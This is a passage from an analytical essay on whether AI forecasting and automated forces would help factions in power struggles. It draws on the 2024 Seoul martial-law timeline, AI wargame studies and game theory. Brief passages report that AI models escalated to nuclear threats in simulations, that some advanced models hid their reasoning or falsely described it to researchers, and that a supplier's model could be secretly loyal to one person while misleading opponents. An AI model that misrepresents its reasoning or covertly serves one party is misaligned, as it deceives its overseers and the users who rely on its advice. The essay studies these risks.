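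Military researchers are working on the thinking part of the cycle. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a system that would let US Army commanders simulate possible actions during an operation. Early experiments showed both possible benefits and practical constraints.

AI might also shorten the other steps, by drafting orders or finding the right person to call. But an officer who has to choose a side will still want to know what other officers are doing, and may wait to find out, even if one side gets faster advice from AI.

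### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television on the evening of 3 December 2024. Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* gives the time as 10:23 p.m., though other accounts put it a few minutes later. Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law* explains that the president must lift martial law if a majority of members of parliament demand it. The opposition therefore had to get enough members into the building before soldiers could stop the vote.

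The main opposition party called an emergency session at 10:40. By 10:50, police were blocking access to parliament, according to BusinessWorld.

The soldiers took longer. According to an account in Asia Business Daily, airborne troops arrived 48 minutes after the ordered time of 11 p.m. because a unit had neglected its preparations, expecting the deployment to be cancelled. Helicopters carrying special forces also waited about 12 minutes for permission to enter Seoul's airspace, although their crews told air-defence controllers they were on an emergency mission. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports they received permission at about 11:11.

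According to Asia Business Daily's *Possibility of Elite Personnel from Subangsa Special Task Force*, soldiers began trying to enter the main building at about 12:27 a.m. Members' aides and party officials had barricaded themselves in with office furniture, but some soldiers broke windows and got inside at around 12:30.

At about 1 a.m., all 190 members present voted to demand an end to martial law. Asia Business Daily's *This is my workplace!* reports that the offices of the president and prime minister then delayed for about two and a half hours, saying it was hard to gather enough ministers for a cabinet meeting. Yoon lifted martial law at 4:30 a.m., according to CSIS's *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea*.

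| Step | Approximate time | What seems to have limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition calls its members to parliament | 17 minutes | Thinking and communication |
| Members gather and vote | 2 hours 20 minutes | Travel, police and parliamentary procedure |
| Airborne troops reach parliament | 48 minutes late | Poor preparation |
| Soldiers are inside the building before the vote | 30 minutes | Barricades and soldiers' willingness to use force |
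| President lifts martial law after the vote | 3 hours 30 minutes | Leaders' willingness to give way and the cabinet meeting |

The opposition spent very little of this time deciding what to do. Even if that took all of the first 17 minutes, instant advice would have cut the time between declaration and vote from about 157 minutes to 140, making the process only 1.12 times as fast.

The loyalty of soldiers and police mattered as well as their movements. About 1,500 troops took part in the operation, according to Defence Ministry data in *1,500 troops, 100 military vehicles, 12 helicopters deployed*, and some were in the building half an hour before the vote. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively, according to the translation of its verdict in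 *Special Note*.

The speed of the vote still mattered. Asia Business Daily reports that more airborne troops were sent to parliament but had to turn back when martial law ended, and that there was a plan to bring other units to Seoul later on 4 December. If members had taken until morning to assemble, they might have faced a much larger force.

A forecast could have saved the opposition more time than fast thinking did. If its leaders had expected the declaration a day earlier, they could have kept members close to parliament and avoided much of the two hours and 20 minutes it took to gather and vote. So a predictive edge may be most useful before a crisis begins, when people still have time to move. But the leaders would have needed to trust the forecast enough to act on it, and members could not have stayed overnight in the building every time the risk rose slightly.

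### AI models as opposing strategists

The bottleneck matters less in a contest that consists mainly of messages, threats and other moves that AI systems can make themselves. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) considers a future in which AI models guide rival countries and exchange dozens of moves a day. Leaders might be afraid to intervene because the other side's AI would keep making moves while they deliberated.

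Mazarr gave strategy scenarios to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and had them respond to one another's moves. Even models aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn into a series of moves and countermoves that led towards conflict. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because it comes from only a few scenarios and models.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more controlled test with 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, two AI models led rival nuclear powers. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one. Some scenarios had a deadline and others were open-ended.

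Payne scored actions on a scale that runs up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The forecast errors below are average distances on that scale between the action a model predicted and the action its opponent took. The records exclude three games in which models played copies of themselves.

| Model | Average forecast error | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
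| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 1–3 | 3–5 |

The most accurate forecaster won the most games overall, but accuracy did not reliably predict who won individual games. GPT-5.2's forecasts were nearly as accurate as Claude's, yet it lost every open-ended game. It tended to underestimate how aggressive its opponents would be, and they learned that they could safely escalate against it.

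GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline, which surprised opponents that had learned to expect restraint. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. A forecasting advantage built up over many turns can therefore fail when an opponent is about to lose anyway and has no reason to hold back.

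These games can't show the value of faster thinking, because both models chose their actions simultaneously on every turn. They also can't fully isolate the effect of deadlines, because Payne built each deadline into a particular scenario, and other features of that scenario may have contributed to the change.

The models also never chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing, and both sides made nuclear threats in 95% of games. Payne describes an earlier study by Lamparth and co-authors in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

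League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result. In their first two versions of a border crisis between nuclear powers, the models chose their own aims and avoided war. In the third, the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. This suggests that escalation may depend on the goal a model receives. But the researchers ran each version only a few times, and their models could invent moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list.

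Escalation would be especially harmful to a faction with a small edge. If its AI adviser tries to win every dispute outright, it may push a weaker rival into an all-or-nothing showdown, where the edge helps least.

Simulations can also make decisions look faster and easier to carry out than they are. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an AI system played Russia in an Arctic crisis against defence attachés from NATO countries. It put realistic pressure on them but poorly represented leaders' psychology and the friction inside institutions. Such friction delayed the troops in Seoul. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) warns that language models in a wargame can determine both what a side attempts and what then happens. A simulated order might therefore succeed at once, with no pilot waiting for clearance and no soldier reluctant to use force. Matlin argues that such games should not guide responses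 to real crises without a safety case that others can audit.

### If machines carry out the orders

Automated forces would speed up parts of the cycle that better advice cannot. In the earlier ten-hour example, six hours remain after thinking becomes instant. Suppose three of those are spent persuading officers and three moving troops. Machines that obey immediately would cut the cycle to three hours, 3.3 times as fast as the original. A rival with equally fast AI but human soldiers would still need six hours, so the faction with machines could act twice as often.

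Deciding faster in a crisis would be a large advantage even if both factions' forecasts were equally accurate. This advantage would come from controlling the machines, so a small predictive edge would matter mainly if it had helped the faction gain that control.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a tension in military robotics between AI's speed and human control of each decision. It proposes that people set the overall mission and leave most of the execution to machines. In a struggle for power, this arrangement could remove the many people who might delay or refuse an order. Passive soldiers at parliament in Seoul helped members gain time to vote, and machines would not delay in this way unless someone had designed them to.

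Machines would still have to cross a city and get past barricades, so a faction using them could not decide and act as quickly as a trading firm. The machines would also carry out the faction's mistakes faster than human troops would. If a leader wrongly predicted that a show of force would make opponents surrender, there might be no reluctant officer to delay the order while the leader reconsidered.

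## Rivals who adapt or have the same tools

If two factions buy the same forecasting system, neither gains an edge over the other, however accurate the system is. Suppose faction A has a Brier score of 0.20 and faction B has 0.22 (lower is better), so A has an edge of 0.02. If both switch to a system that scores 0.15, the edge disappears, although both forecast better. If only B switches, A falls behind by 0.05, even though its own forecasts are no worse.

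Forecasts can still change a struggle when rivals share them. Two factions that agree about who would win a showdown have less reason to fight, and both gain an edge over anyone who lacks the forecasts.

### Tools that spread

Rivals can catch up by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

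The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged behind the most advanced models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The lag seems to be longer for hacking and computer security. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months, and a British government institute estimated four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones.

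None of these figures measures political forecasting, but the Metaculus tournaments can be used to estimate roughly how much a lead of a few months improves forecasts. Between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, the bot team gained about 19 points on the professionals, or roughly two points a month. At that pace, a faction four months behind its rival would give the right answer a 55% probability when the rival gave 60%. From spring to summer 2026 the bots gained only one point, which would narrow the gap to 59.4% against 60%.

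A faction that can subscribe to the same closed model as its rival does not have to wait for an open one. It can also buy forecasts. Alexander names FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen as sellers, and estimated in November 2026 that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind these specialised systems. Hiring a team of superforecasters instead would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Intelligence Online's *Redpoint Advisors s'aventure dans l'anticipation des conflits* (2026) reports that an American intelligence firm launched an AI tool in late October that uses local data to estimate a given country's risk of conflict and protest.

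### Models that companies keep to themselves

The best public model may be well behind the best private one. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The article, which drew on more than two dozen sources, also reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and that people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use.

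Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose a company uses a model privately for six months before releasing it, and open models match it three months after the release. Someone who relies on open models is then nine months behind the company, although the delay between public releases is only three months.

In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues warned that a company's leaders might hide how capable its internal systems were. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Rose Hadshar said that AI would make it easier to turn wealth into better knowledge. A rich person who hires human investigators has to wait while they work, but could pay for millions of AI copies working at the same time.

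Competition could also narrow the gap. According to 80,000 Hours, if AI companies come to rely less on expensive training and more on extra computing power when models are in use, more companies might be able to compete at the frontier.

The evidence from late 2026 supports both expectations, since good forecasting tools are spreading within months while companies hold back their strongest models. But the advances Mills describes are in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, but that does not show it could predict political events such as a cabinet split. Sources also said that some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave researchers a false account of it, so even a faction with sole access might not be able to trust their advice.

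Rivals may find it hard to judge how far behind they are. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the famous Millennium Problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, that year. A faction estimating the strength of a rival's private system would be forecasting AI capabilities, a subject on which even the best forecasters have done badly.

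### How long a lead has to last

A 93-day lead outlasts a three-day coup. In the earlier example of 11 contested decisions, A's 63% chance of winning most of them does not depend on how long its lead lasts after the final decision.

The length of the lead matters much more in an executive coup. Suppose A and B contest one decision a week for 200 weeks. If A has a 55% chance of winning each decision for the first 13 weeks and B then catches up, A has only a 54% chance of finishing ahead, compared with 92% if A keeps its edge throughout.

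If A always gets the newest model and B always gets one from 93 days earlier, A has an edge every week. The size of that edge depends on how much forecasting improves in 93 days. The edge would disappear if progress stopped or B got access to the same models.

### People who know that someone is predicting them

Rivals can also reduce an edge by changing their behaviour. Traders weaken a published pattern by acting on it, and citizens avoid the words they think censors are looking for. A political opponent can even act at random.

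Suppose B contests one of two bills each month, and A can prepare to defend only one. B gains 3 if it contests the budget and 2 if it contests the education bill, but gains nothing if A has prepared for that bill. If B contests the budget 80% of the time, A will prepare for the budget every month, and B will gain an average of only 0.4 a month.

B does better by choosing at random, with a 40% chance of contesting the budget. It then gains 1.2 on average, whichever bill A prepares for. Better forecasting can't help A because B's choices follow no pattern, though a spy who learned B's choice each month could reduce B's gain to zero.

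This defence has limits. People are bad at acting randomly, and a judge with firm convictions will not decide a case by tossing a coin. B also has to contest the less valuable bill more often than the budget. Because B has to give up some of its best options to stay unpredictable, A can gain something from its forecasts even when B knows about them.

### What using an edge gives away

In the 1960s, the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied repeated contests in which one side knows something the other does not. They found that the informed side may do better by ignoring what it knows, because acting on the knowledge reveals it.

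For example, suppose one of two committees controls a large budget. A knows which one, while B thinks each is equally likely. Every week A lobbies one committee and B blocks one. A gains a point if it lobbies the committee with the budget and B has blocked the other. B can see which committee A lobbies, but not whether A gains anything.

| A's strategy | Average total after 1 week | Average total after 100 weeks |
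|---|---|---|
| Always lobby the valuable committee | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Choose at random every week | 0.25 | 25 |
| Choose at random for 99 weeks, then lobby the valuable committee | – | 25.25 |

If A lobbies the valuable committee in the first week, B sees this and blocks that committee from then on. In a very long contest, A can't average more than 0.25 points a week against a sensible opponent. A could average the same by choosing at random, so its private knowledge is worth almost nothing.

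Other kinds of knowledge stay useful after a rival discovers them. Suppose instead that one committee is a trap, where A loses a point whenever B attacks it there. If A knows which one, it can avoid that committee every week. B will soon work out why, but can do nothing about it. In general, Aumann and Maschler showed that the informed side should reveal all, some or none of its knowledge at the start, and then act as if it knew only what it had revealed.

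The result assumes the hidden fact stays the same. If the valuable committee changed at random each week, B could learn nothing about this week's committee from A's choice last week, so A could use its knowledge every time and average 0.5 points. Many political forecasts are like this, because knowing how Friday's vote will go is little help in predicting the next one. But a forecast that a certain general is disloyal may stay useful for years, and A could reveal it by suddenly avoiding him.

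Even when each forecast is soon out of date, B may notice that A keeps being right and start copying A's moves or looking for the source of its forecasts. During the Second World War, Britain read coded messages about enemy supply convoys in the Mediterranean. Before attacking a convoy, it often sent a reconnaissance aircraft where the crews would see it, so that they would blame the aircraft rather than suspect that Britain had broken the code.

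In a one-off contest, A should use everything it knows, as it does in the last week of the example, because it has no future rounds to protect. This is a problem for the view that small edges compound, because a faction that saves its edge for a coup gains nothing from it in the meantime, while one that uses it every week gives rivals more chances to notice. Saving the edge also works only if the coup comes before rivals catch up, and they may need only a few months.

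### False signals

A rival that knows which model a faction uses can try to distort the faction's forecasts. If the model is public, the rival can run its own copy and see how different rumours change the forecast. So as AI tools spread, a faction's edge shrinks both because rivals have the same forecasts and because they can learn how to distort the faction's. A private model's forecasts are harder to distort because rivals can't test the model.

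Suppose that in 20 weeks out of 100, A's coalition partner is about to leave. Stories about its unhappiness appear in 16 of those weeks and in 8 of the other 80, so when a story appears, there is a 67% chance that the partner is about to leave. B then plants false stories in 36 more of those 80 weeks. The chance falls to 27%, but a system that learned from the old pattern will still forecast 67%.

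If A loses 20 by granting favours in response to each false story, it loses 720 in total, slightly more than it would lose from seven walkouts at 100 each. Once A notices the deception, it can stop overreacting, but it will learn little from the stories, because the chance of a walkout is 27% when a story appears, compared with 20% in an average week.

B's knowledge of A's model is also private, and B may reveal it by using it too often. B might therefore do best to behave predictably for years and deceive A only in a crisis. By then, A's long record of accurate forecasts would have made it overconfident.

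The supplier of a model could also deceive its users. Davidson and colleagues warn that a system secretly loyal to one person could help that person fully while giving opponents misleading advice. Two factions could then subscribe to the same product and get forecasts of unequal quality.

### Giving legislatures, courts and the press the same AI

One proposed safeguard is to ensure that the institutions that check a government have AI as good as the government's own. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing AI that is good at strategy with the public where this is safe, and otherwise with a wide group that includes auditors and representatives of every political party. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar would particularly like legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have very good AI systems.

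Without such a policy, the executive may gain an advantage even if nobody intends it to. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* points out that the executive has more responsibilities than the other branches of the US government, and so more opportunities to use AI. Equal access could help a legislature, like the dictator's allies in Svolik's model, recognise a power grab early.

Sharing an AI system is difficult when it is powerful enough to be a security risk. In April 2023, Marginal Revolution's *AGI and the division of powers within government* asked how to stop members of Congress from passing on what they learned, and whether a president could call the system a weapon and veto other people's access. It also asked whether a rival presidential candidate would have any access. If each of the 435 members of the House of Representatives had an independent one in 1,000 chance of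 leaking something in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 35%.

Davidson and colleagues partly answer this by proposing different access rules for different abilities. They would not share military AI widely, and would give hacking tools first to the people who protect important computer systems. They think strategic advice is usually safe to share, so leaks of it would matter less. They also accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, though a government can't change its contracts with AI suppliers on its own, and other powerful people might resist losing their access.

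Hadshar also warns that a tool that helps citizens coordinate against a coup could help the plotters too. Some safeguards may only change who is most likely to seize power. For example, closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for their executives to stage a coup, but gives officials more opportunity to abuse their own position.

If every institution used the same system, they could all make the same mistake or be misled by the same false signal. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) is open to judges choosing their own AI models, but warns against one company's product dominating the courts. If judges chose independently, though, some might end up with worse models than the executive has.

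Rivals with equal access to AI would still have unequal information. A president receives reports from the security services that a court or newspaper cannot feed into its own system. Rivals would also differ in their power to act on a forecast. South Korea's parliament could vote to end martial law, so an early warning would have been very useful to it, whereas a newspaper with the same warning could only have published it.
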